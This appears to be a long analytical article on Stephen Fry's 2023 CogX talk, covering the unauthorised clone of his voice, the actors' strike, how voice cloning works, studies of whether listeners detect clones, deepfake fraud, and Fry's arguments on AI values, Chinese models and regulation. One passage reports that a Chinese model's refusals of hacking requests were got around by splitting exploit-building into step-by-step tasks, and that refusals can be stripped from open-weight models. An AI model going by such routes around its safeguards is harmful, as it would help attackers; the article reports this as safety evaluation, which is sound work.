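# Stephen Fry's 2023 CogX Festival talk on the dangers of artificial intelligence

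## Fry, the festival and voice cloning before September 2023

On 14 September 2023 the British actor and writer Stephen Fry gave a talk about artificial intelligence (AI) at the CogX Festival, a technology conference in London. News reports concentrated on the moment when Fry played a documentary narration in what seemed to be his own voice, then told the audience that a machine had produced it. Most of the talk dealt with other subjects, including human values, rivalry between states, regulation and the possibility of conscious machines. Fry spoke during a Hollywood strike that was partly over AI. Eight months earlier, Microsoft researchers had shown that three seconds of recorded speech were enough to imitate a stranger's voice.

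### Fry's interest in technology

Fry has appeared in films such as *Gosford Park* and *V for Vendetta*, but his reading of the British Harry Potter audiobooks matters most for the talk. Jim Dale narrated the American version, as Taylor noted in *Actor Stephen Fry says his voice was stolen* (2023), a Fortune report from the day after the talk.

He is also a longtime computer hobbyist. At CogX, Fry (2023) dated his fascination with AI to the 1970s. He bought his first computer in 1982 and went online later that decade, before the World Wide Web existed and when he knew nobody else who used the internet. Fry (2017) gave those details in a lecture on 28 May 2017 at the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales, whose organisers had asked him to propose a reform of the internet to mark 500 years since Martin Luther's Reformation.

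Much of the CogX talk already appears in the Hay lecture. Fry said he had once expected the internet to dissolve borders and end tribalism, but trolls, fraudsters and propagandists had changed his mind. He called most of the familiar complaints about social media "small potatoes" beside the coming merger of AI, robotics and internet-connected household devices. He predicted that much of the human workforce, including office workers, would become obsolete, though he thought people might move to other jobs instead of losing work altogether. He called artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that think as well as people do, inevitable, and cited a 2013 survey of experts whose median guess for its arrival was 2040. After that he expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He also expected large benefits, such as earlier diagnosis and faster drug development.

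In 2017 Fry argued that technology has no "moral valency", meaning no moral values of its own. A printing press could print *The Origin of Species* or *Mein Kampf*, and the choice lay with whoever ran it. At CogX he would make an exception for AI. He argued that since nobody had ever stopped a technology, societies should make new ones safer, as they had done with cars through driving lessons and seat belts. His one-word advice was "Prepare", and he complained that politicians were ignoring the subject during a general election. The BBC's *Hay Festival 2017* (2017) led with the warning and his criticism of "technophobes". That September he returned to the theme in a lecture for the telecoms company Nokia, whose event page, *Stephen Fry "The future of humanity and technology"* (2017), also includes a filmed conversation with him about AI.

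Fry was not new to the subject in 2023, but his memory of his earlier remarks was slightly imprecise. He told the CogX audience that he had lectured at Hay seven years earlier, but it had been six. He also recalled predicting there that every app and insurance company would soon advertise ordinary software as AI. The transcript on his website does not include this prediction, though he may have made it in an aside or somewhere else.

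### CogX

Charlie Muirhead and Tabitha Goldstaub founded CogX. Eventbrite's *CogX Festival* listing gives the founding year as 2015, but the first festival took place in June 2017. It covered the effect of AI on industry, government and society. CogX counted 1,300 people that year and 22,000 in 2019, before the pandemic moved the event online. By 2023 the programme had expanded to include health, climate technology and ethics, and its theme was "How do we get the next 10 years right?"

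The 2023 festival ran from 12 to 14 September at the O2, an arena in south-east London, and at sites nearby. Fry spoke on the last day. When announcing the venue in May, CogX (2023) forecast 90,000 visitors, and some accounts still give that number as the turnout. Afterwards CogX put attendance at "over 27,000". The later figure is better because it is a count of people who came, though it also comes from the organisers.

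The audience was largely from business. Passes cost from £45 for the exhibition to £4,995 for reserved seats and private lunches with speakers. Other speakers included Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, the technology critic Tristan Harris and Queen Rania of Jordan. CogX titled Fry's session "How to use AI as a force for good". According to a machine-made transcript, he began with a version of that title, then added "as if".

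### AI in the actors' strike

Fry told the audience that he belonged to the American screen actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, and that it had been on strike for "close on three months". The strike had begun exactly two months before his talk. SAG-AFTRA's (2023) timeline shows that its film and television contracts expired on 12 July, its board voted to strike on 13 July and the strike took effect at 12:01 a.m. Pacific time on 14 July. Taylor's report in Fortune was also wrong to say that the strike started "last month", which would mean August. Hollywood's writers had been on strike since 2 May, so their strike does not explain either error.

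SAG-AFTRA, which says it represents about 160,000 performers and media workers, had more grievances about money than about anything else. It wanted an 11% rise in the first year, against the studios' offer of 5%, and a share of streaming revenue. SAG-AFTRA's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023) sets out its demands on AI, which were informed consent and fair pay whenever a studio made a "digital replica" (an AI-made copy of a performer's voice or likeness) or used AI to change a performance substantially.

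The worry behind these demands was that a studio might not need to hire the actor again. The union's magazine explained that software could now build new performances out of old footage, and the studios already held the copyright in decades of it. SAG-AFTRA called the combination "a dire risk to a performer's livelihood". In *Writers strike*, written for the Associated Press, Dalton (2023) thought it very unlikely that AI would displace many actors within the three years of a new contract. He added that both sides knew how hard it is to regain in the next contract what was conceded in the last. That seems to best explain why a technology that had harmed so few people so far could help to hold up a deal.

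The studios' actual proposal is less clear. According to the union, they wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and use their likenesses forever without consent. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, spoke of one day's pay. The studios' bargaining body, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, called this a deliberate distortion and said its offer required consent both to create a replica and to use it. The union's version comes from a bulletin in which it put the studios' position in its own words, under the heading "Them", so it is better evidence of what performers feared than of what the studios proposed.

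In the same bulletin, the union accused the studios of wanting to train new AI systems on actors' performances without consent or payment. This was the union complaint closest to Fry's own. But the strike concerned film, television and streaming work, and a better Hollywood contract would have done little for someone whose voice was copied from an audiobook. The strike lasted until 9 November 2023, when SAG-AFTRA (2023) told members to return to work under a tentative agreement.

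Dalton also said that imitation voices seemed more advanced than imitation faces. Union members who made their living from voiceovers had noticed that film-makers had already recreated the voices of the late Anthony Bourdain and Andy Warhol for documentaries.

### How voice cloning works

Voice cloning means making software that speaks any text in a particular person's voice. It extends ordinary text-to-speech, the technology used in satnavs and screen readers. *Voice Cloning*, a survey by Azzuni and El Saddik (2025), divides such a system into three parts.

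1. **Text analysis.** The software writes out numbers and abbreviations in full, works out where the stresses and pauses should fall, and converts spelling into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. This is the stage at which "though" and "tough" part company.
2. **The acoustic model.** A neural network takes the phonemes and predicts how they should sound: how long each lasts, how the pitch rises and falls, and the timbre that makes one person's voice different from another's. Its output is often a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment.
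3. **The vocoder.** Another network turns that chart into a waveform, the signal that drives a loudspeaker.

The target voice usually enters at the second stage, and there are two main ways to add it. Engineers can fine-tune a model that has already been trained on many speakers by training it further on recordings of one person. Or they can add a speaker encoder, a network that condenses a short clip into a list of numbers describing the voice. The acoustic model then receives that list along with the phonemes. Researchers call this method "zero-shot" cloning because the system needs no further training for the new speaker.

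Both methods differ from splicing, in which an editor cuts up old recordings and rearranges the pieces. The editor can use only sounds the speaker once made, each piece keeps the pitch and pace of its original sentence, and the joins tend to be audible. A voice-cloning model generates every sound afresh, so it can pronounce a name the speaker never said and give it the intonation the new sentence needs. Fry drew this distinction on stage when he said that his clip was no "mashup".

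The amount of audio needed to clone a voice depends on what the model has to learn from it. Older systems learned to speak from the target's recordings or from a fairly small group of speakers. They typically used dozens of hours of one person or hundreds of hours of several, preferably clean studio recordings. Seven long novels read by one professional are that sort of material, and the matching text is in print. A system already trained on thousands of speakers needs far less audio of a new one. It has already learned how English sounds and how voices differ, so the sample only has to show which voice to copy.

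### What cloning systems could do by early 2023

In January 2023, Microsoft researchers published the result that best marks the state of the art at the time. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) described VALL-E, a system that could imitate a voice from a three-second sample. The researchers trained it on 60,000 hours of English audiobook recordings by about 7,000 readers, while earlier systems had used at most 600 hours.

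Instead of a spectrogram, VALL-E used the output of a codec, software that compresses sound. The codec cut speech into 75 slices a second and described each slice with eight numbers, so ten seconds of speech became a grid of 750 by 8. VALL-E could then generate speech by predicting these numbers, much as large language models, the systems behind chatbots, predict text. It was trained to maximise *p*(C | x, C̃), the probability of the grid C for the new speech given the phonemes x, which determine the words, and the grid C̃ of the sample, which determines the voice. One network predicted the first number for each slice in sequence, a second network filled in the other seven, and the codec turned the finished grid back into sound. When the researchers withheld the sample from the first network, the rate of wrong words did not change, but an automatic score for likeness to the speaker's voice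 fell from 0.585 to 0.236.

In the listening tests, VALL-E imitated each voice from three seconds of speech by a person who was not in its training data. Six native speakers rated how much the result resembled the real person, on a scale from 1 to 5. The same test was run on YourTTS, an earlier system that anyone could download.

| Likeness to the real speaker (1 to 5) | Audiobook readers (40 speakers) | Speakers with varied accents (60 speakers) |
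|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | 3.45 | 3.70 |
| VALL-E | 4.38 | 3.81 |
| Real recordings of the same person | 4.50 | 4.29 |

On audiobook speech, VALL-E's copies scored within about a tenth of a point of the real recordings, which is inside the margin of error. On varied accents the gap was four times as wide, and VALL-E barely beat YourTTS, though YourTTS had the advantage of training on most of those speakers. Only six raters took part, and they judged single sentences. VALL-E also sometimes slurred, dropped or repeated words. Still, a professional reading a book aloud in English was close to its easiest case. The researchers warned that someone could use such a system to impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification.

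In early 2023, free software could produce a passable likeness of a voice, a laboratory could produce a near-perfect one under good conditions, and film-makers with recordings of a dead man could recreate his voice convincingly. In 2026, anyone can download models that clone a voice from three seconds of audio, such as those in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) and in *Voxtral TTS* (2026). *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice cloner that runs in real time on a smartphone.

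## The cloned voice played on stage and the deepfake warning

Fry played the clip to explain why AI had become an issue in the actors' strike. He had just shown the audience four Degas-style portraits of himself made with the image generator Midjourney. He then promised to play a documentary narration in his real voice, "and then an AI version". He introduced the recording as an extract of himself "performing the commentary" for a film about Dutch resistance groups.

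The narration runs to about 125 words, most of a minute at a normal pace. It follows Lau Mazirel, a Dutch lawyer who in 1937 hears two German scientists at the Paris World Exposition explain how they plan to purify the German race. She travels to Germany and finds Hitler building camps. The Dutch census records every citizen's religion, so she warns her government what would happen if the Nazis obtained the records, but the government ignores her. After the invasion, Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the Reichskommissar of the occupied Netherlands, appoints the SS officer Ferdinand aus der Fünten to rid the country of its Jews.

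When the recording ended, Fry said, "Now let's hear the AI version," then told the audience they had already heard it. "I said not one word of that. It was a machine."

Fry didn't play a real recording for comparison or ask the audience whether they had suspected a trick, so we can't know how many people the clip fooled. The conditions favoured it, because Fry had told them whose voice they were about to hear, he was there in person, and nobody had a reason to listen for flaws.

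The transcript of the talk is machine-generated and garbles most of the names. Mazirel becomes "Lao Maduro", and the SS rank Hauptsturmführer becomes "hoped stoom fewer". These errors are not evidence that the clone mispronounced words, because the transcript garbled the rank when Fry himself repeated it after the clip. In the transcript, the narrator also dates the German invasion to 14 May 1940, four days too late, which could be a mistake in the script or another transcription error.

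### The case against a splice

Fry expected people to suspect an edit of old recordings, but he said such mashups are "completely obvious" and gave two reasons why this was not one. The narration contained German and Dutch names and terms that do not occur in the Harry Potter novels. The voice was also "flexible", with its words "modulated to fit the meaning of each sentence uniquely".

The names are good evidence that the audio was not spliced from Fry's Harry Potter readings. An editor could not have cut "Hauptsturmführer" whole from those readings, and a version built from separate syllables would probably have sounded disjointed. But Fry had recorded a great deal besides those novels, so the names do not rule out a splice from other material. The intonation is better evidence against that, but Fry judged it by ear and offered no other analysis.

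Neither reason rules out voice conversion, in which a person performs the script and software makes their voice sound like someone else's. The intonation would then come from the performer and only the timbre from the software. The result would still be a clone of Fry's voice, but making it would be less impressive than what he described.

Listeners also cannot tell from the clip what its maker trained the software on. Fry said that "they" had used his readings of all seven novels, but not how he knew. His claim is plausible, though VALL-E had already shown that cloning a voice required far less audio. The best evidence that the narration was artificial is that Fry, who would know, denied having read it.

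### What is known about the clip's origin

Fry said someone had made the clip without his knowledge or permission. He had heard about it "six months or so" earlier, which would mean around March 2023, although the transcript is muddled at this point. He sent it to his agents on both sides of the Atlantic, who "went ballistic" and had not known such a thing was possible.

He did not identify the maker or the software, or say how the clip had reached him. It is also unclear whether any released film used it. TechInformed, a technology news site that covered the festival, reported that a documentary had used the clone. Fry did introduce the clip as film commentary, but he claimed at the same time to have performed it, which was part of the trick. After the reveal he called the clip only a "new narration".

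Around the end of February 2023, Channel 4 broadcast a documentary in which the real Fry travelled to Amsterdam to tell a story of the Dutch resistance. According to *Actor Stephen Fry Shares True Story of Dutch Artist, Cellist Who Forged Identity Cards* (Ghermezian, 2023), it was about Willem Arondeus and Frieda Belinfante, whose forgeries saved thousands of Jews. Arondeus also led a raid on Amsterdam's records office that Mazirel had helped to organise. The film's subject and date are close to the clip's, which could mislead people, but there is no known connection between the two.

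### Fry's forecast

Fry's immediate worry was that someone could also use the voice to read "anything from a call to storm parliament to hard porn", or to endorse a product, without his knowledge.

He then told the audience that he had said to his agents, "you ain't seen nothing yet". He said it would not be long before full deepfake video was just as convincing, then immediately corrected himself, saying that it already was, "but at a cost", and that the cost would soon tumble "into the realm of free or as good as". TheWrap's *Stephen Fry 'Shocked' After Discovering AI Ripped Off His Voice* quoted the first half but not the correction. Without the correction, a forecast about price becomes one about quality. The full version is harder to satisfy because it requires that convincing video existed in 2023 and then became nearly free.

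Fry had explained earlier in the talk why he expected the price to fall. The supercomputer ASCI Red, the fastest in the world in the late 1990s, had cost $45 million, and by 2006 a PlayStation 3 could match its speed. He preferred to think of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a fall in cost more than a rise in power. He also compared the AI products of 2023 to Karl Benz's first car, which was impressive but "by no means the finished article". He gave no date beyond "soon".

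In January 2024, about four months after Fry's talk, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in which President Biden appeared to tell them not to vote in the state's primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that Steven Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the call. A magician named Paul Carpenter made the audio for $150 using ElevenLabs, which offered instant cloning from $5 a month. Regulators fined Kramer $6 million. Telling people not to vote is milder than urging them to storm parliament, as in Fry's example, but it is the same kind of abuse.

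### Whether listeners can tell a clone from the real voice

A voice clone like the one Fry played has to sound like the right person and also sound human. Researchers have tested these qualities separately, and the results differ.

Barrington and colleagues tested both, using ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 American speakers from two recordings each. In the test of likeness, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial. They judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time. The median listener made that mistake with two real people whose voices were similar only 11% of the time, so listeners were not just answering "same" to every pair.

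Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, found clones less convincing than Barrington did. They asked 1,290 listeners to judge the voices of 100 public figures, and in 41% of responses the listener thought a clone and a real recording came from different people. But listeners also thought this about two real recordings of the same person 31% of the time. People sound different from one interview to the next, and using a clone raised the rate by about ten percentage points. Barrington's speakers had recorded all their clips for one study, which probably explains why listeners matched their voices so much more easily.

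Neither experiment reproduces the situation at CogX, where much of the audience must have known Fry's voice well. In more than three-quarters of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener failed to pick out the public figure's name. Some evidence suggests that people judge clones of familiar voices more harshly. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* compared how friends and strangers rated recordings and clones of people's voices. Friends rated the clones as less trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings, or at best about equal, while strangers tended to prefer the clones. The participants were not trying to detect fakes, so this is only indirect evidence that a Fry fan would have noticed something wrong.

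The other test is whether a voice sounds human. Barrington and colleagues played single clips to a separate group of 300 listeners and asked whether each was real or AI-generated. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, asked groups of 50 British listeners the same question. They cloned 40 speakers from about four minutes of audio each, and one version of the test also included generic AI voices that weren't clones of anyone. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran a public online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 speech systems, including commercial ones. The figures below show how often listeners took each kind of clip for a real human.

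| Test | Artificial voices judged human | Real voices judged human |
|---|---|---|
| 220 American speakers and their clones | 39% | 67% |
| 40 speakers and their clones | 58% | 62% |
| The same 40, with generic AI voices mixed in | 70% | 72% |
| Commercial systems in the online game | 39% | 64% |

A perfect listener would score 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. In the tests with 40 speakers, people could barely tell clones from real voices. Lavan and colleagues measured this with d′, which is *z*(H) − *z*(F). H is the share of real voices judged human, F is the share of clones judged human, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means listeners could not tell them apart, and the average was 0.10 in the test with only clones and real voices.

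The researchers stripped breaths, hesitations and background noise from all the recordings, including the human ones. This removed some of what makes a real voice sound real, which may have helped the clones. That is a weakness when applying the results to phone calls, but it matters less for Fry's clip because a documentary narrator is also supposed to sound clean.

The Dutch narration should have been easier to identify as fake because it was longer than most of the clips in these experiments, which lasted about a sentence. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips more accurately. But the listeners who were asked to spot AI in the experiments knew that some of the voices were fake, and Fry's audience did not.

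Smaller studies have produced more dramatic results. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 scam-call openings to 22 people, who classified only 37.5% of them correctly, worse than guessing. But the AI voices were stock voices, not clones, and the human half of the clips came from just two speakers, who may well have sounded artificial because they were reading scripts with the "ums" already written in. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of a recording they thought were synthetic. They too did worse than chance when the speech was entirely synthetic. Varying what participants were told about the source of the recordings had no overall effect on accuracy. Fry's false introduction may therefore have mattered less than one would expect, although these participants were listening for fakes.

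Training helps a little. In the online game, players' accuracy rose from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, and levelled off at around twenty rounds. Software does much better. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time, though only about 84% on systems built like VALL-E, and detectors often fail on systems they were not trained on. Most also work on a finished recording, as Barrington and colleagues pointed out, so they can't help someone during a phone call.

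Müller, who also works for the voice-AI company Resemble AI, and Choong concluded instead that the main danger may be that people stop believing genuine recordings. In an earlier version of the game in 2021, people correctly identified 72.9% of fakes and 72.7% of real clips. By 2026 they identified 71.2% of fakes but only 64.1% of real clips.

That may be right, but the comparison does not show that people have become more suspicious in daily life. The two games used different recordings. Lavan and colleagues also found that the same human voices seemed human 81% of the time when the alternatives were generic AI voices, but only 62% of the time when they were clones. Better fakes in a test make people doubt the real clips too. This effect could explain at least some of the fall since 2021, and it does not necessarily extend outside the test.

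### Deepfake video since the talk

Fry's claim that convincing deepfake video already existed in 2023 is fairly well supported. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 24 people watched videos drawn partly from Celeb-DF, a 2019 collection of celebrity face-swaps. Viewers could not reliably tell real from fake, and their eye movements and brain activity showed no sign of unconscious detection. They did worst with people they recognised, and were right about only 23% of the better fakes of familiar faces. The researchers suggested that famous people may be easier to fake because there is more footage to train on. That would apply to Fry, who has been on television for decades.

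A meta-analysis of 56 studies, cited by Müller and Choong, found that people's overall accuracy across all types of deepfake was 55.5%, slightly above chance. But Barrington and colleagues mention a large study in which people told real political speeches from fabricated ones at least 80% of the time. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), an in-person test of 80 people, hearing and hard-of-hearing participants both caught about 90% of the fakes in which only the sound was false. They may have been able to check the voice against the speaker's lips, which Fry's audience could not do with an audio clip.

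Video also seems to have lagged behind voice for a while. A film-maker told Documentary magazine that he had commissioned a deepfake of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He wanted it to be almost impossible to distinguish from the real man. The result was "closer to a video game character", but he was delighted with the voice clone.

Criminals could use deepfake video for fraud before it was perfect. By February 2024, a finance worker had paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer, a case Müller and Choong list among the harms of the technology. The victim of such a call has seconds to judge a small, compressed picture and is probably thinking about the payment.

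The price fell about as Fry expected. In September 2025, two years after his talk, OpenAI launched Sora 2, a model that generates short videos with speech, in an app that was initially free within limits. Users could put their own face and voice into a scene after making a brief recording. The app was supposed to require people's consent before using their likeness, but within weeks the actor Bryan Cranston had complained to SAG-AFTRA that people were using it to make videos of him. OpenAI expressed regret and tightened its controls.

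## The wider argument on jobs, values, rival states and regulation

Fry opened the talk by asking the audience to remember an image of a family on a beach, making sandcastles with their backs to the sea. He explained it only near the end. In between, he covered the cloned voice and argued at greater length that people would find AI hard to control even if they agreed that they should.

### Pandora, parrots and the motor car

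Fry first admitted to being a poor forecaster. He repeated his story from Hay of early faith in the internet and later disillusion, and compared the internet to Pandora, whose name means "all-gifted" in Greek, and who opened a jar that the gods had told her to leave shut. Every kind of evil flew out, and only hope stayed inside. Fry had already made the comparison in a conversation with the entrepreneur Damian Bradfield, published by Penguin (2019). At CogX he asked whether anyone could be foolish enough to trust AI after the experience of the internet. His warning against optimism is fair, but his admission that he is hopeless at prediction also gives listeners a reason to doubt his gloomier forecasts.

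He then played down the chatbots of 2023. He borrowed the linguist Emily Bender's phrase "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that string words together by probability without understanding them, and added his own version, "advanced autocorrect". Language models do learn by predicting what comes next, but the phrase is now a poor guide to their abilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, ran five models on three sets of school competition problems for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and every model scored at least 95% on every set. Those problems were public, so memory may have helped. Memory is a weaker explanation for the scores on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model has to rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. The top scorer, Mythos Preview, passed about 80% of the hidden checks on its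 work. A high score does not settle whether a system understands anything, and Fry's claim that chatbots lack self-awareness is a separate question.

Fry compared the AI of 2023 to Karl Benz's first car, which people had dismissed as smelly and unreliable because they could not picture motorways or car parks. He seems to have dated the car to 1895, but Benz patented it in 1886. Technology, Fry said, "is not a noun, it is a verb". He quoted the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, a favourite of his friend Steve Jobs, on skating to where the puck is going to be. He also predicted that AI models able to improve themselves would advance faster than any earlier technology.

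The best evidence on that prediction comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had staff at the company for eleven weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. When it counted models from all developers, the rate was only 1.4 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. AI that speeds up a company's research is also some way short of a model that improves itself unaided, but Fry was right about the general direction.

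### Values for machines

The talk centred on an argument about "moral valency", the phrase Fry had used at Hay for whether a technology carries values of its own.

1. Most technologies carry no moral values, and their users supply them.
2. AI has to be an exception, so people must give it values.
3. People do not agree on which values.
4. China and Russia will build AI with their own values, and it will spread.
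5. Western countries will limit their AI to protect their citizens, and so will hold weaker weapons than their rivals.
6. To draw level, they would have to adopt their rivals' ethics.

To support his claim about ordinary technology, Fry reused his printing press example and added that a gun does not know its target. He needed only the weaker point that a press cannot prefer one text to another, which is true. That point holds despite the possible objection that a gun's design already favours some purposes, since a gun is far better for killing than for anything else.

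AI learns from whatever its makers feed it. Left to scrape the whole internet, Fry said, it would take in racial supremacism and religious fanaticism, and "some of the slime might stick". He wanted it to give more weight to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* than to *Mein Kampf*, and to treat human life as supremely important and all people as equal. This part of his argument holds up well, because training leaves a model with some values even if its developer declines to choose them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned American companies that when they adopt a model, they also bring in the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it.

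His remedy is weaker. He proposed "primary directives" that an AI could not break, like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics. Many of Asimov's robot stories are about those laws conflicting or misfiring, and developers in 2026 still cannot install a rule that a model never breaks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused when testers gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits step by step. GLM-5.2 is also an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make it work, run it on their own machines and strip out its refusals.

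Fry raised the problem of disagreement over values and then said he would "drive over" it. He thought the framers of the US Constitution had been luckier, since they shared a broad Enlightenment consensus. The comparison works against him because the framers fought over slavery and agreed to count three-fifths of the enslaved population when sharing out seats in Congress, while Fry's own list of values includes the equality of all races and of men and women. Skipping the problem matters because the rest of his argument treats "the West" as having one set of values to defend, although Western countries disagree, both with each other and internally, about free speech, religion and the proper reach of the state.

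### Chinese values and Chinese models

Fry said there could be "no question" that China was building AI to put the Communist Party above the individual, treat criticism as treason and approve of informers. He predicted in a single sentence that Russia's AI would follow Russia's values too. He offered no evidence about either country.

Later tests of Chinese chatbots support a milder version. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. MeriTalk reported that, in an earlier CAISI evaluation, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as American models did. CAISI is not neutral. When NIST, its parent agency, announced the DeepSeek results, the US commerce secretary declared that "American AI dominates". But a tester trying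 to alarm Americans would be unlikely to publish a figure as low as 7% for English.

Fry's claims about how the Chinese state uses AI at home are better supported. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, concluded that Chinese systems make censorship and surveillance more effective. We can learn little about camera surveillance in Chinese cities from how politely a chatbot answers in English.

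He also predicted that Chinese AI would "crawl into and contaminate every corner of our digital world", and gave TikTok as an example of the reach Chinese services already had. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, described how the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had since adopted Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The models were cheap, easy to adapt and good enough. The House Homeland Security Committee pointed out that a company can rename such a model and build it into other products, which makes its origin hard to trace.

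Fry was right that Chinese AI would spread, but "contaminate" implies that it would spread ideology too. A model used to count stock would rarely produce party propaganda. Hidden security flaws and commercial dependence seem more pressing risks for these companies than imported ideology, and the committee gave both considerable attention.

Fry's claim that Chinese developers have "no such scruples" is also not quite true. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed the open release of its GLM-5.3 model on safety grounds. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quoted a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed that no Chinese lab had publicly done this before. Fry was talking about scruples over surveillance, though, and a delay over hacking risks does not show that Chinese developers have those.

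### Whether restraint makes Western AI weaker

Fry's reasoning about the arms race is too hasty. He said that Western citizens would rightly insist on limiting their own AI's power to watch and report on them. He argued that this would strengthen China's "Big Brother AI" in an arms race where the West would "deliberately choose less powerful weapons".

That is probably right for surveillance itself. A country that restricts face recognition will collect less data, buy fewer systems and get less practice. But banning one use does not make a model worse at chemistry, programming or defending a network. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, prohibits social scoring, and a developer can comply without making its model less capable. Fry's broader claim would follow only if surveillance improved AI in general, perhaps by supplying training data or state money, and he did not argue that it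 does. Surveillance of a country's own citizens is also of little use as a weapon against another country.

By the usual measures, the United States has stayed ahead of China in AI. In testimony to a House committee, Mahmood cited an estimate of the average gap since 2023 by the research group Epoch AI. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and its July assessment put GLM-5.2, released in June, level with an American model from December 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with the best closed models only on hacking and security tasks.

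| Comparison | How far behind |
|---|---|
| Chinese models on average since 2023 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.3, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |

The House Homeland Security Committee argued that a six-month lead was no longer a safe assumption in cybersecurity. It cited a Chinese model that could build complete exploits about as well as an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is close to six months, but the Chinese model was free to download. The committee also accused major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to harvest the output of American models and copy their abilities. If so, part of China's progress depends on access to stronger American models.

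These figures don't show that restraint has no drawbacks. The American lead has many possible causes, including money and access to chips, and the United States has so far passed few of the limits Fry had in mind. His argument would better fit a limit on the growth of models' general abilities, since a country that slowed that growth while its rivals did not would end up with weaker AI.

Fry finally argued that parity would mean "surrendering our values to theirs". He compared this to the Cold War, when Western spies became as ruthless and deceitful as the people they were fighting. He concluded that AI would reduce freedom, security and privacy "all in the name of protecting" them. The danger is real, because governments do use foreign threats to justify powers at home, but Fry presented a temptation as a necessity. A democracy can try to match a rival's cyberdefences without copying its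 censorship. In response to Chinese models, the committee recommended building an American open-weight alternative and keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Those measures restrict what companies can buy, but don't require citizens to inform on each other.

### Regulation

Fry proposed making AI safer through rules like those for cars, as he had at Hay. At CogX he also cited the rules for aircraft and broadcasting. He conceded that people still die on the roads, but said traffic mostly moves safely. He joked about adding an AI regulator to Ofcom and Ofsted, the British regulators for broadcasting and schools.

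He said these controls on motoring came "almost from the very beginning". Some did, but Britain did not make new drivers pass a test until 1935, nearly half a century after Benz's patent, and did not require people in front seats to wear seat belts until 1983. These delays weaken the comparison, since Fry had just argued that AI would move faster than any earlier technology.

Fry was encouraged by news from the previous day, when Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had been in Washington. He told the audience that they had announced an "overwhelming consensus" for regulation. The phrase was Musk's summary of a closed meeting that senators had called. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell complained at CogX that the industry had held up regulation for so long that officials were "running around like headless chickens", as Taylor (2023) reported in a separate Fortune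 article.

The consensus did not produce a law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three serious proposals for the most advanced models. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

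- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast models' abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

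People who agreed that there should be rules still fought for a long time over what they should be. Anthropic, which had long called for strong regulation, circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might even make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release.

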